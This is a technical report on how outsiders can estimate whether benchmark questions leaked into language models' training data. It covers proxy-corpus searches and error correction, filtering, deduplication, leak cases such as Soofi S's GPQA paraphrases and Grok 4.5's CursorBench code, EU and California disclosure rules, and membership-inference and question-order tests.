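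Differences between the corpora may not explain all of the disagreement. Singh and colleagues flagged items only where doing so revealed a significant estimated performance gain, and they measured that gain on Llama 1 for Meta's corpus and on the smaller Pythia models for the Pile. For GSM8K, MATH and MBPP, their loosest threshold would have flagged up to about 90% of the items, but the matches made no measurable difference to Pythia's scores. Singh and colleagues suggest that the Pythia models may have been too weak to benefit. The thresholds also varied by model. For TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, they were between 13% and 23% for the Llama models and between 33% and 35% for Pythia.

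Some of the agreement is also doubtful. The Pile predates HumanEval and BIG-Bench Hard, so the items flagged there must match common code, stock phrases or older sources of the same questions. A fairer test would apply one fixed threshold to Llama 1's corpus and to the first version of RedPajama, which imitates it, but Singh and colleagues did not search RedPajama.

Comparisons between two public corpora avoid the problem of different models, and they also show large differences. Elazar and colleagues found 67.5% of RTE in RedPajama but only 0.13% in the Pile. They found 45.5% of AESLC, a benchmark in which the model writes subject lines for emails, in the Pile but only 0.1% in RedPajama. AESLC's emails come from the energy company Enron, and one of the Pile's 22 sources is a collection of Enron emails.

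General measures of similarity would not have predicted these differences. Elazar and colleagues found that the Pile, RedPajama, C4 and OSCAR are quite similar in their most common words. Counting identical documents does not help much either, because it misses documents that differ only slightly in formatting. For example, peS2o is a cleaned version of S2ORC, a collection of academic papers, yet the two have no identical documents.

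*Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens* (2025) tested a related inference by using one public corpus to estimate how much unwanted Chinese-language content another contained. The estimates worked well between the Pile and C4, which have similar distributions, but poorly for Dolma. A proxy that works for one corpus may therefore fail for another, and outsiders cannot tell whether it works for an undisclosed corpus.

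### Correcting a rate for the proxy's errors

A proxy search resembles a medical test with known types of error. It flags some items that the developer never collected, and it misses some that the developer did collect. Two quantities describe how often this happens:

- **Sensitivity** is the share of the items in the developer's web text that the search flags.
- **Specificity** is the share of the items missing from the developer's web text that the search leaves unflagged.

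The observed rate combines correct and false flags:

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a search flags 28% of a benchmark, about the rate for MMLU in DCLM-baseline. The table applies the formula to two invented pairs of sensitivity and specificity.

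| | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (invented) | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Specificity (invented) | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Calculation | 0.18 / 0.5 | 0.08 / 0.7 |
| True rate | 36% | 11% |
| Flagged items that the developer collected | 77% | 37% |
| Unflagged items that the developer collected | 20% | 1.6% |

The same observed rate could therefore mean that the developer collected more than a third of the benchmark or only about a ninth. The last two rows matter when comparing a model's scores on flagged and unflagged items. In case A, one in five unflagged items is in the developer's web text, while in case B, nearly two thirds of the flagged items are missing from it.

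The formula also shows when a proxy is useless. DCLM-baseline is too old to contain copies of GPQA, so its sensitivity to them is 0 and its specificity is 1. The formula then gives 0/0, which means an observed rate of zero is compatible with any true rate.

No published study seems to have measured both quantities for benchmark items in a commercial model's web text. The nearest figures are for ChatGPT outputs rather than benchmark items. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023) checked 494 outputs by hand and found 150 on the web, but only 70 in a pool of public corpora.

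A developer could measure both without releasing any training text, by searching its own data and a public corpus for the same items and publishing the result for each item. Outside researchers could do something similar with an open model, by treating its training corpus as undisclosed and estimating the contents from another corpus. The results would still apply only to that pair of corpora and that benchmark, because sensitivity depends on how copies of the benchmark items are distributed.

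### Choosing and combining proxies

An outsider can reduce both types of error by using a proxy corpus that ends at the model's training cutoff. A corpus that ends before the cutoff misses later copies the developer could have collected, which lowers sensitivity. One that runs past the cutoff includes copies posted too late for the developer to collect, which lowers specificity. For example, if a model's cutoff is the end of April 2025, an outsider should exclude the 74.2% rate for GSM8K in the May crawl, although the pages behind it may have been online before the cutoff.

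The date of a corpus's newest text is not enough to infer what a developer collected. The Pile's Common Crawl pages, for example, are spread over seven years, so only some of them are recent. Some corpora also omit whole sites. *Dated Data* points out that RefinedWeb, another corpus made from Common Crawl, excludes Wikipedia because its makers expected developers to add it separately. RefinedWeb would therefore be a poor proxy for a developer's data when the benchmark quotes Wikipedia.

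Pooling several corpora covers more of these gaps. The Pile contains little of RTE and RedPajama contains little of AESLC, but the two together contain at least 67% of RTE and 45% of AESLC. Pooling also lowers specificity, since a developer may have used only one of the sources in the pool.

*Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) describes a pool of the Pile, Dolma, RefinedWeb and RedPajama, built as a stand-in for ChatGPT's training data. These corpora overlap, and both Dolma and RedPajama include a copy of C4. A question that appears in both may come from a single web page, so the second match doesn't independently confirm the first.

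Because the size of the errors is unknown, a range is better than a single rate. Across the Pile, DCLM-baseline and the six crawls from 2025, MMLU's rate ranges from 9% to 28%, so a developer who collected a large amount of web text probably has at least a tenth of MMLU. GSM8K's rate ranges from 0% to 74%, which is too wide to conclude anything about a particular developer. WinoGrande's rate is zero in all eight corpora, so a large leak from ordinary web pages is unlikely.

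### Searching the live web

Li, Guerin and Lin avoided the choice of a corpus by searching the web itself. They audited six multiple-choice benchmarks in four steps:

1. They combined each question with its correct answer to form a search query, leaving out the wrong options.
2. They searched for the query with Bing, limiting the results to the period in which the developer had collected its data. Where they did not know the period, they used January 2017 to the model's release.
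3. They compared each page with the query using METEOR, a measure of similar wording that researchers developed to evaluate machine translation. It tolerates inserted phrases and different word forms. A page counted as a match if its recall score, which reflects how much of the query it contained, was above 0.75. To avoid accidental matches, they penalised changes in word order and compared only passages up to twice the query's length.
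4. They looked up the page's address in Common Crawl's index. This took 2.5 terabytes of storage, whereas the full text of the crawls grows by about 20 terabytes a month.

The table shows the results for October 2020 to October 2023. C-Eval is a set of Chinese exam questions.

| Benchmark | Items | Found online | Also in Common Crawl | Contamination rate | Share of online items in Common Crawl |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
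| C-Eval | 1,346 | 618 | 616 | 45.8% | 99.7% |
| MMLU | 13,987 | 4,285 | 4,077 | 29.1% | 95% |
| ARC-Challenge | 1,172 | 372 | 336 | 28.7% | 90% |
| HellaSwag | 10,042 | 1,690 | 1,247 | 12.4% | 74% |
| CommonsenseQA | 1,221 | 44 | 20 | 1.6% | 45% |
| WinoGrande | 1,267 | 54 | 14 | 1.1% | 26% |

The rates run from about 1% to 46%, although the study's conclusion gives the upper figure as 47%. For MMLU and ARC-Challenge, they are within a few points of the rates that Xu and colleagues found in DCLM-baseline with a different matching rule. For HellaSwag, the rate is 12.4%, while Xu and colleagues found zero, probably because METEOR accepts looser matches.

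The last column is evidence about premise 2. Across the six benchmarks, 89% of the items that Bing found were on at least one page whose address is in Common Crawl's index. An exam question that is on the web is therefore very likely to be available to a developer who uses Common Crawl, but the developer may not have used the snapshot that contains it. The 89% may be too high for the web as a whole, since search engines favour prominent pages, which Common Crawl is more likely to visit.

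Li, Guerin and Lin checked their method against Meta's own contamination figures for Llama 2. Their method flagged 8.3% of HellaSwag and 8.7% of MMLU, while Meta had reported 8.4% and 11%. The study did not compare the flags item by item, so the similar totals could come from different items. However, the largest Llama 2 model's advantage on flagged HellaSwag items was 7.3 points with their flags and 7.4 with Meta's, which suggests that the two sets of items have something in common.

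The close match also depends on the dates chosen. Li, Guerin and Lin limited this search to 2017 to 2020, although Meta gave September 2022 as the cutoff for Llama 2's pretraining data. A search up to 2022 would presumably have found more, since MMLU's rate for the following three years was 29.1%. The HellaSwag figures are also hard to reconcile. The study gives 8.3% both as the rate for the earlier period and as the increase from that period to the later one. The later rate was 12.4%, so an increase of 8.3 points would put the earlier rate at about 4%, half of what Meta reported.

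The method also has practical limits. Bing charged about $15 per 1,000 queries, or $900 for the whole study, and limited query length, which ruled out reading-comprehension benchmarks with long passages. Pages that had gone offline before the search would usually be missing from the results. This makes older contamination look rarer than it was, which may explain part of the sharp growth over time that the study reports for exam questions. The search also cannot find private data that a developer bought or commissioned.

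Checking only a page's address is another weakness, because Common Crawl may have saved the page before someone added the question or after someone removed it. *Common Crawl × Hugging Face Storage Buckets* describes an index of 2.19 billion page captures from April 2026 that anyone can query online, and that gives the location of each saved page in the crawl's files. An auditor could now use it to retrieve the page as Common Crawl saved it and check that the question was there. A new audit is overdue, since *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant*, from May 2026, still repeats the rates that Li, Guerin and Lin found for 2020 to 2023.

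## What developers remove from web text and what they add to it

Developers may discard a collected page that contains a benchmark item before training, which makes a proxy search overestimate contamination. Items that are on none of the collected pages may also enter the training data by another route, and the search then underestimates contamination. Commercial developers seldom describe what they remove or add in detail, so most of the evidence comes from open projects.

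### Extraction and quality filtering

*FLUX* (2026) describes a pipeline that turns Common Crawl pages into training text, and it reports how much text remains after most of the steps. The first step extracts the readable text from each page's HTML. From the same 10,000 crawl files, two extraction programs each produced about 54 billion tokens of English, while a third produced only 35.5 billion. A page can therefore lose its test questions before any quality filter runs. Extraction can also damage the text it keeps. Standard extractors often collapse the indentation that Python programs need, according to *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (Droste, Fitzek and colleagues, 2026), which reports on Soofi S, an open model from a German research consortium.

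Next, the FLUX pipeline removes adult sites and sets aside text that is not in English. It then rejects documents that are too short, too repetitive or full of unclosed brackets. It also deletes individual lines of boilerplate, and drops the whole document if these deletions remove more than 5% of its tokens. In one test, 42.4 billion tokens remained after only the site check, the language check and deduplication, compared with 27.2 billion after all the rules were applied.

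Rules that delete lines can remove part of a test item and leave the rest. C4, for example, keeps only lines with closing punctuation, which would remove the answer options from many multiple-choice questions but leave the questions.

The harshest step comes last. Two classifiers grade each document, and the pipeline keeps it if either gives it a high enough score. One is the classifier behind DCLM-baseline, which selects text that resembles instruction data and plain-language explanations from Reddit. The other selects text that resembles benchmarks. Its makers built it as follows:

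1. They computed embeddings for the training portions of nine benchmarks, including MMLU, ARC and HellaSwag, and for about a million web documents.
2. They scored each document by its highest cosine similarity to any benchmark question.
3. They took about 100,000 documents from the top tenth as good examples and about 100,000 from the rest as bad ones.
4. They trained a fast classifier to tell the two groups apart by their words and word pairs.

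Together, the two classifiers kept 27% of the text they graded. Combined with the earlier rules, that leaves about 17% of the English text.

If pages with benchmark items survived at this average rate, filtering would remove most leaks. They probably survive more often, because a page of ARC's test questions resembles ARC's training questions more closely than almost any other web page does. The survival rate matters even for widely copied items. In the earlier example, a developer had an 88% chance of collecting at least one of a question's 20 independent copies. The chance that at least one copy reaches the training data is 29% if 17% of collected copies survive filtering, and 81% if 80% survive. Nobody seems to have published the survival rate for pages with benchmark items.

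Selecting benchmark-like text may also raise scores without any leak. A model trained on FLUX text averaged 51.9% on nine benchmarks, compared with 50.5% for one trained on DCLM text, but training questions from those same nine benchmarks shaped the classifier.

The error from using a proxy corpus depends on how its makers filtered it. A raw Common Crawl snapshot contains many pages that any developer would discard, so it tends to overstate contamination. A heavily filtered corpus may lack pages that a more lenient developer kept.

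Filtering also affects how often an item appears in training. Droste and colleagues used web data that its makers had sorted by quality. In the first phase of training, they repeated the best and the machine-written portions two to six times and left out the medium-quality portion. They repeated one scarce collection of German web pages 8.4 times. A leaked question on a highly rated page would have appeared in training several times, making the model more likely to retain it. A proxy search that checks only whether an item occurs would miss this repetition.

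### Deduplication

Developers also remove repeated text. The FLUX pipeline splits each paragraph into short sequences and looks them up in a Bloom filter, a compact record of the sequences it has already processed. It drops a paragraph if too many of its sequences are already in the filter, and drops the whole document if too many of its paragraphs are duplicates.

Deduplication normally keeps the earliest copy of an item, so it mainly reduces how often the item occurs. It can still remove an item entirely if another filter follows. In FLUX, the quality classifiers run after deduplication. If a poor page containing a question is processed before a good page containing the same question, deduplication may delete the good copy, and the classifiers then discard the poor one. Deduplicating by paragraph can also separate a question from its answer if the question has appeared before but the explanation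 below it is new.

Developers deduplicate to very different degrees. FLUX removed duplicates across two snapshots. FineWeb, another corpus built from Common Crawl, was not deduplicated across snapshots, so a page that Common Crawl saved many times may appear many times in the corpus. The number of copies of an item in a proxy corpus is therefore poor evidence of how often it appeared in a particular model's training data.

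### What a low decontamination count shows

FLUX's developers also decontaminated their data, using a tool from the Allen Institute that looks for n-grams shared with the nine benchmarks. They checked about 62 million documents, or 60 billion tokens, and removed 243 documents that matched 517 benchmark items. MMLU accounted for 117 of the documents and 322 of the items, and HellaSwag for 73 documents and 82 items.

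Only about four documents in a million matched, which *FLUX* calls negligible. That is a fair description of the corpus, but the match rate is a poor measure of how much of a benchmark the corpus contains. If the 322 MMLU items are all different test questions, they make up 2.3% of the test. DCLM-baseline has about 63 times as many tokens as this sample and would presumably contain more of the benchmark even if matching documents were equally rare.

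The count also depends on the matching rule. FLUX found about two documents per billion tokens that matched MMLU. The search of DCLM described earlier, which required only a shared run of ten words or tokens, found 66 per billion for MMLU-Redux alone. The texts searched also differ, but a gap this wide suggests the FLUX rule was much stricter.

It is also unclear whether the 243 documents came from raw pages or from the finished corpus. *FLUX* states that decontamination preceded extraction and filtering, but it describes the 62 million documents as part of the FLUX corpus, and their 60 billion tokens equal the amount used to train its largest model. The count shows what survived filtering only if the 243 documents came from the finished corpus.

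A wording check also misses reworded items. Spiesberger and colleagues applied several published decontamination methods to the semantic duplicates they had found, and together the methods removed 11% of the CodeForces pairs and 0.6% of the MBPP pairs.

Decontamination makes a proxy overstate the number of close copies, but only for benchmarks that the developer checked. A developer cannot remove a benchmark's questions from its training data before the benchmark exists, and it may not bother to if it does not plan to report results on that benchmark.

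### Text that a web crawl does not contain

Droste and colleagues list every source of Soofi S's training data, which shows how much material can come from outside public web crawls. One source is a licensed archive of 193 million articles from 916 German newspapers and trade publications, which supplied 1.3% of the text for the first training phase. Much of this archive is probably behind paywalls, where public crawlers cannot collect it, and the licence prevents the consortium from publishing it. Textbooks and exam collections that a developer buys would be just as inaccessible to outsiders, and they are more likely than news articles to contain test questions.

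Another 9% of that phase came from code repositories, whose files an ordinary web crawl often misses. The Soofi S data also includes machine-written material based on this code: reviews, questions and answers, rewritten functions, teacher-student dialogues, and translations into other programming languages. If a repository contained HumanEval's solutions, this process could produce several altered versions of each.

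Droste and colleagues also used machine-written versions of ordinary web pages, including paraphrases, question-and-answer pairs and translations. These exist only in datasets made for training. A test question on a Chinese page, for example, could enter the data as an English sentence that was never on the web. Searching Common Crawl might reveal the original page, but not how many versions the developer made from it.

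Some developers deliberately train on benchmarks' training portions. Soofi S's training data includes English and German paraphrases of the training portions of 25 benchmarks. Droste and colleagues note that Olmo 3 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 models used similar data. This is legitimate if the developer discloses it, but it puts the benchmark's files in the developer's pipeline, where a small error can add the test questions to the training data too.

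Some models seem to have been trained on whole test files. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) found that Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base could reproduce 34.6% of the questions in GPQA's main set, with their options and answers. In one published example from MMLU and another from HumanEval, it continued through the test questions in their original order. This suggests that Baidu's training data contained copies of the files, although the copies could have come from the web. A pretrained model from DeepSeek reproduced no GPQA questions in the same test. The January 2025 crawl contained 0.9% of GPQA, so it would have been a very poor guide to contamination in at least one of these models.

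Conversations with users, which are private by default, can also bring benchmark data into training. Balloccu and colleagues (2024), in *Leak, Cheat, Repeat*, reviewed 255 papers that had used OpenAI's models. They estimated that in one year researchers had exposed about 4.7 million samples from 263 benchmarks to the models, under terms that allowed OpenAI to train on them. Only OpenAI knows how many it used, if any. Training on user data is well established. For example, Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* announces a model trained on trillions of tokens of data from Cursor, a coding tool, including records of how users worked with their code.

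Post-training data is often the least visible, because developers commission much of it or generate it with other models. It includes example answers, pairs of better and worse answers, and problems for reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a problem and receives a reward if its answer is correct. Developers need many difficult problems with checkable answers for this, and benchmarks are a ready source.

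### ZebraLogic in Olmo 3's reinforcement-learning data

Spiesberger and colleagues found exact copies of at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic's 1,000 logic puzzles in the reinforcement-learning data for Olmo 3's instruction-following version. They give a figure of 70% for the larger puzzles alone. The Allen Institute, which had reported the model's ZebraLogic score, has since corrected the data.

The effect on the score is less certain. Olmo 3 scored 18% after training on example answers, 28.4% after training on pairs of answers and 32.9% after reinforcement learning. Spiesberger and colleagues found no copies in the pairs of answers, so they attribute the first rise to better reasoning and the final 4.5-point rise mostly to the leak. But reinforcement learning on other problems could also have produced the final rise. Comparing scores on the copied puzzles with scores on the rest would not settle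 this by itself, because copies are more common among the larger puzzles, which are harder.

Even with half the test in its training data, the model solved only a third of it. In this form of training, developers normally use the answer to grade the model's attempts, not as text for the model to learn to predict. A leak at this stage may therefore have less effect than the same leak in example answers, and it may leave less of the wording for later contamination checks to detect.

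Researchers could find the copies because the Allen Institute had published the data. Spiesberger and colleagues warn against concluding that Olmo 3 is unusually contaminated, since outsiders cannot run the same search on closed models' training data. Blaming open developers for contamination found in their data would also discourage them from publishing it.

### GPQA in the training data for Soofi S

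The leak in Soofi S came from a misleading label. GPQA has no training portion, but on Hugging Face all its test questions are labeled "train" by default. The program that assembled the paraphrased training questions selected data by label, so it included GPQA. The resulting dataset contained paraphrased GPQA questions in English and German, including some from GPQA Diamond, a subset that developers often report scores on.

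Soofi S came out in mid-July 2026, and people outside the project soon found GPQA questions in the published dataset. The Decoder's *German AI consortium releases Soofi S, an open 30B model* (2026) reported the consortium's correction on 24 July. An audit found the same error for TruthfulQA, BLiMP and Inverse Scaling, but Droste and colleagues had not reported scores for those benchmarks. They removed the GPQA scores, withdrew the group of "held-out" benchmarks that had included GPQA, and recalculated the averages for all 16 models in their comparison.

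The team had tracked benchmark scores throughout training without noticing a problem. GPQA Diamond rose gradually from 32.3% to 43.4% in the phase that included the leaked questions. HumanEval rose by 18.3 points in the same phase and the science and mathematics part of MMLU by 9.0, so the GPQA gain did not stand out. The whole dataset of paraphrases made up about 0.05% of the text available for that phase.

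A comparison with Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano, which has the same architecture as Soofi S, gave a weak warning sign of a leak. According to The Decoder, Soofi S originally outscored Nemotron by 9.6 points on GPQA Diamond. Without GPQA, Soofi S's average on English benchmarks is only 0.6 points higher than Nemotron's. But Soofi S also led by 15.4 points on one set of mathematics problems, so a large lead on a single benchmark would not have proved a leak.

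The consortium now checks every dataset against a list of approved portions and searches its final data for n-grams from its benchmarks. The list addresses the cause of the error. The n-gram search alone might have missed the error because the questions were paraphrases.

### Cursor's code in the training data for Grok 4.5

SpaceXAI released Grok 4.5 on 8 July 2026, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). It had trained the model jointly with Cursor, which it had acquired. In a footnote to the announcement, Cursor disclosed that the training data had accidentally included an earlier copy of Cursor's source code. This gave the model an advantage on CursorBench, Cursor's coding benchmark. Cursor left the model's CursorBench score out of the announcement, removed the code from the data for future models and began a larger update of the benchmark.

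The footnote does not explain how the code helped, and Cursor says the size of the effect is unclear. The copy may have contained solutions to some of the tasks. It may also have helped without containing solutions, since a programmer who knows a codebase can find and fix a fault faster than a newcomer. In that case, searching for test questions and answers would not have found the leak, even with full access to the data.

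Outsiders learned of this leak only because the company disclosed it. They could not have found the code in a public corpus or searched the training data for it.

### What disclosure laws add

Two laws now require developers to describe their training data. Under Article 53 of the EU's AI Act, developers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of the content they trained on. This requirement has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and developers of older models have until 2 August 2027 to comply. California's Assembly Bill 2013, in force since 1 January 2026, requires a high-level summary of the datasets used to develop generative AI systems available to Californians.

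The EU summary is more useful for this purpose. The European Commission's template for it covers every stage of training. Developers must name large public datasets, give the period in which their crawlers collected pages, and list the top 10% of the domains they scraped, ranked by amount of content. Smaller companies may list fewer domains. Developers must also state whether they used licensed data, user data or AI-generated text.

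An outsider could use this information to choose snapshots from the right period and check whether a developer had scraped a site known to host test questions. The summary would not show which of the site's pages the developer took or which it kept after filtering. Small datasets can also go unnamed, because under the template, developers name a public dataset only if it makes up more than 3% of the public data of its type. The paraphrased questions in the Soofi S data fall far below that share.

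The Californian law requires developers to disclose the sources or owners of their datasets, the approximate number of data points and the dates of collection. They must also say whether they bought or licensed data, cleaned or modified it, or used synthetic data. They can give most of this information in general terms.

Neither law requires developers to report overlap with benchmarks, and a summary could have complied with either law while omitting all three leaks. The EU summary can help researchers choose a better proxy, but neither law provides enough detail to correct a contamination rate.

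### Which way the errors run

The combined effect of removal and addition depends on how common an item is on the web. Let w be the probability that the developer collected a page with the item, s the probability that a copy then survived processing, and a the probability that the item entered by another route. If the routes are independent, the probability that the item is in the training data is

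P = 1 − (1 − w × s)(1 − a)

The table applies this to two items, with invented values.

| | Widely copied exam question | Recent specialist question |
|---|---|---|
| Collected from the web (w) | 90% | 1% |
| Survived processing (s) | 50% | 50% |
| Entered by another route (a) | 5% | 5% |
| In the training data (P) | 48% | 5.5% |

A proxy that perfectly matched the developer's collected pages would give 90% for the exam question, nearly twice the true figure, and 1% for the specialist question, less than a fifth of the true figure. Searches of raw web text are therefore more likely to overstate contamination for old, widely copied benchmarks such as MMLU and to understate it for newer ones such as GPQA.

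The final table gives the direction of each error when the other factors stay the same.

| Difference between the developer's data and the proxy | Effect on the proxy's estimate |
|---|---|
| The developer discards pages that the proxy keeps | Overstates contamination |
| The developer keeps pages that the proxy's makers discarded | Understates it |
| The developer selects text that resembles benchmarks, and the proxy's makers did not | Understates it |
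| The developer removes more duplicates | Overstates how often the model saw an item, but barely changes the share of items found |
| The developer repeats high-quality text | Understates how often the model saw an item |
| The developer removes text that matches the benchmark's wording | Overstates close copies, with little effect on reworded ones |
| The proxy's makers removed such text, and the developer did not | Understates close copies |
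| The developer adds licensed or private text | Understates contamination |
| The developer adds code repositories that the proxy lacks | Understates it, especially for programming benchmarks |
| The developer adds benchmarks' training portions | Understates it if test questions slip in, and otherwise misses only legitimate practice |
| The developer adds machine-written rewrites or translations | Understates reworded copies |
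| The developer trains on user conversations | Understates it if users submitted test questions |
| The developer's post-training data contains test questions | Understates it, even if the proxy matches the pretraining corpus exactly |

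## Testing the model for signs that it has seen a benchmark

A corpus search cannot find benchmark items that reached a model through private or post-training data, but these items may still affect how the model behaves. Several methods therefore test the model itself. Some need the probability that the model assigns to each token of a given text. Anyone can compute these probabilities for a model with open weights, but major commercial providers increasingly withhold them, as *Uncovering the Tells* (Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues, 2026) points out. Other methods need only the text that a model generates, so outsiders can try them on commercial models too.

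### Scoring one text at a time

The simplest form of membership inference uses the model's loss on a text. A language model gives each token a probability based on the tokens before it, and the loss is the average negative logarithm of these probabilities:

loss(x) = −(1/T) × Σ log p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁)

Here T is the number of tokens in the text x. Training lowers the loss on the training text, so a low loss may mean that the model trained on x. It may also mean that x is easy to predict, like a proverb or a standard legal notice.

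Min-K% Prob is a score meant to reduce this problem by averaging the loss over only the K% of tokens with the lowest probabilities. An unseen text usually contains a few words that the model considers unlikely, and training on the text should make those words more probable. Suppose a text has five tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.02. The average loss over all five, using natural logarithms, is 1.45. With K set to 40, the score uses only the last two tokens and is 3.11. The auditor flags the text if the score is below a chosen threshold.

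Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, tested five such scores on the Pythia models, which were trained on the Pile. The Pile has a held-out test portion, so they could compare texts the models had seen in training with similar unseen texts. They measured success by AUC, the probability that a score ranks a random training text as more likely to be training data than a random unseen text. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1. On the largest model (12 billion parameters), loss and Min-K% each had an AUC of about 0.52 for Wikipedia articles. Of the seven kinds of text tested, computer code was the only one for which any score had an AUC above 0.6.

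Duan and colleagues give two main explanations. First, developers usually train a model on most of its pretraining text only about once, so each text has little effect on the model. The scores worked better on models that had made more passes over the same data. Second, unseen text can overlap heavily with the training data. On average, an unseen Wikipedia article shared about a third of its seven-word sequences with the training data, and an unseen code file shared 77%. A model may therefore predict an unseen text well because it has trained on many of the same phrases elsewhere.

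The scores are also bad at detecting altered copies of training texts. Duan and colleagues replaced a single token in each training text with a random one, and set the threshold to wrongly flag 10% of unseen texts. The loss score flagged none of the altered copies. A random token is unusually disruptive, but when they replaced 5% of the tokens with words of similar meaning, the loss score still flagged only about 2%. An auditor who tests a benchmark's original wording may therefore miss a leak of a slightly different version.

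### How a difference in dates can fake success

Earlier studies had reported much higher AUCs, above 0.7. They had often used articles from before a model's training cutoff as the seen texts and later articles as the unseen ones. Duan and colleagues repeated their Wikipedia test this way, with unseen articles from August 2023 or later. The table shows the AUC for the 12-billion-parameter model.

| Score | Unseen articles from the same period | Unseen articles from August 2023 or later |
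|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.516 | 0.680 |
| Min-K% | 0.517 | 0.719 |
| Loss compared with a second model's loss | 0.579 | 0.796 |
| Loss divided by the text's compressed size | 0.524 | 0.607 |
| Loss compared with that of altered copies | 0.520 | 0.626 |

Both tests took the model and the seen texts from the same sources, so the scores improved because newer articles are easier to tell apart from old ones. The newer articles cover new events and use new terms, which an older model predicts less well whether or not it trained on the older articles.

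Maini, Jia and colleagues (2024) showed in *LLM Dataset Inference* that Min-K% can detect the date of a text rather than its presence in the training data. They took WikiMIA, a popular test set for membership inference that divides Wikipedia text by date, and replaced its "seen" half with articles from the Pile's held-out portion. The Pythia models had trained on neither half, but Min-K% still separated the two halves with an AUC of 0.7.

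The same problem affects benchmark audits. If a model has a lower loss on a benchmark from 2020 than on one from 2026, the older benchmark may have leaked, or its questions may resemble older web text. To distinguish these explanations, an auditor needs unseen questions from the same period, written in the same way, which rarely exist.

Access to the weights doesn't remove this problem. In *How Contaminated Is Your Benchmark?*, Choi, Khanov and colleagues (2025) fine-tune the model on the benchmark and measure how much its internal representations of the questions move relative to one another. They expect the representations of unseen questions to move more. On mixtures with known shares of seen text, their score had an average rank correlation of 0.99 with the share. Other scores were less consistent. One based on compressed size had a correlation of 0.97 on WikiMIA but −1.00 on a set of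 book extracts, where it ranked the mixtures in exactly reverse order. WikiMIA separates seen from unseen text by date, so the strong results on it may partly reflect the same artefact.

Braun (2026), in *Excess Separability*, tried to correct for such differences while looking for signs of training in the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes as it processes a text. Braun used a simple classifier to distinguish suspect items from reference items by their activations, then subtracted an estimate of how well differences in the text alone would separate them. This estimate was so noisy that accounting for its uncertainty raised one result's p-value from 0.0075, which looked significant, to 0.0745. The method did not detect contamination in any model, even those that other researchers had deliberately contaminated.

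### Testing for the order of the questions

*Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) describes a test that does not need unseen questions. Benchmark files list their questions in a particular order, and a model that trained on the file may learn that order. The test compares the probability the model assigns to the whole file in its published order with the probability it assigns after the questions are shuffled. Because the questions are the same each time, their difficulty, style and date cannot explain a difference.

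The test assumes that the questions are exchangeable, which means that any order was equally likely before the benchmark's makers published the file. If so, a model that has never trained on the file has no reason to prefer the published order. To test this, the auditor shuffles the questions m times and counts how many shuffled versions get a higher probability than the published one:

p = (number of shuffled versions with a higher probability + 1) / (m + 1)

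Suppose the auditor tries 99 shuffles, and the model assigns two of them a higher probability than the published order. Then p = (2 + 1) / (99 + 1) = 0.03. If the model had never trained on the file, the published order would rank at least this high 3% of the time.

With 99 shuffles, the p-value can't be lower than 0.01, and stronger evidence would require many more shuffles. Oren and colleagues also use a test that splits the file into blocks of neighbouring questions. In each block, they subtract the average log-probability of the shuffled versions from that of the published order, and then test whether the average difference across blocks is above zero. Suppose a file of 1,000 questions is split into 50 blocks, and the differences average 3 with a standard deviation of 10. The test statistic is 3 / (10/√50) = 2.1, which gives a p-value of about 0.02. If the differences varied less between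 blocks, the p-value could be far smaller with the same number of shuffles.

Oren and colleagues checked the method by training a model with 1.4 billion parameters on Wikipedia text with ten test sets mixed in. The block version detected all seven sets that occurred at least ten times, with p-values below one in a billion, but none of the three that occurred once. In a second experiment, with one to seven copies, detection became reliable at about four.

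They then tested four public models, including Llama 2 and Mistral, on eight benchmarks. The only notable sign of contamination outside MMLU was Mistral's p-value of 0.001 on ARC-Easy. That result is borderline, because a p-value this low is much more likely to occur by chance in about 30 tests than in one.

MMLU was harder to test because some of its files do not seem to be in random order. The test flagged 14 of its 57 subject files for at least one of two models that could not have trained on MMLU: GPT-2, which is older than the benchmark, and a model trained only on biomedical papers. Oren and colleagues removed those files and combined the results for the rest, which gave p-values of 0.014 for Llama 2 and 0.011 for Mistral. They consider these figures only suggestive. Benchmark makers could prevent this ordering problem by shuffling their questions before publication and saying so.

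The order test can prove only that a model trained on the benchmark file, or on something that keeps its order. As Braun points out, it misses paraphrased questions, files in a different format and questions that leaked one at a time. It also misses the exams and websites that a benchmark's questions came from, unless those sources list the questions in the same order.

The order test can miss substantial contamination. Xu and colleagues found more than a tenth of both MMLU and OpenbookQA in the Pile, which Pythia was trained on, but the test gave Pythia a p-value of 0.36 on both benchmarks, so it detected no contamination. The test is designed to detect copies of the benchmark files, and those questions probably did not come from such copies.

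### Combining weak signals

Although a membership score is almost useless for one text, a small average difference over a thousand texts can be convincing. Dataset inference, the method that Maini and colleagues proposed, uses this idea in four steps:

1. The auditor collects a suspect set, which may have been in the training data, and a reference set from the same source that certainly was not. For a novelist, the reference set could be unpublished drafts.
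2. The auditor divides both sets in half and computes many membership scores for the first halves. Maini and colleagues used 52, including loss and Min-K%.
3. A linear model learns which combination of scores best separates suspect texts from reference texts.
4. The auditor applies this combination to the second halves and tests whether the suspect texts look more like training data on average.

The third step is necessary because no single score worked on every kind of text. On 20 parts of the Pile, the method identified the training text every time with 1,000 texts per set, using a threshold of p < 0.1. It gave no false positives when the model had seen neither set.

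The ideal reference set for a benchmark would be unpublished questions by the same writers, but few benchmarks have one. Post-hoc dataset inference, a later variant, instead trains a small language model on part of the suspect data and uses it to write new endings for the remaining texts. These endings serve as the reference set. Because machine-written endings differ from real ones whether or not the audited model was trained on the benchmark, the method then checks whether adding that model's membership scores helps tell the two apart better than the text alone does.

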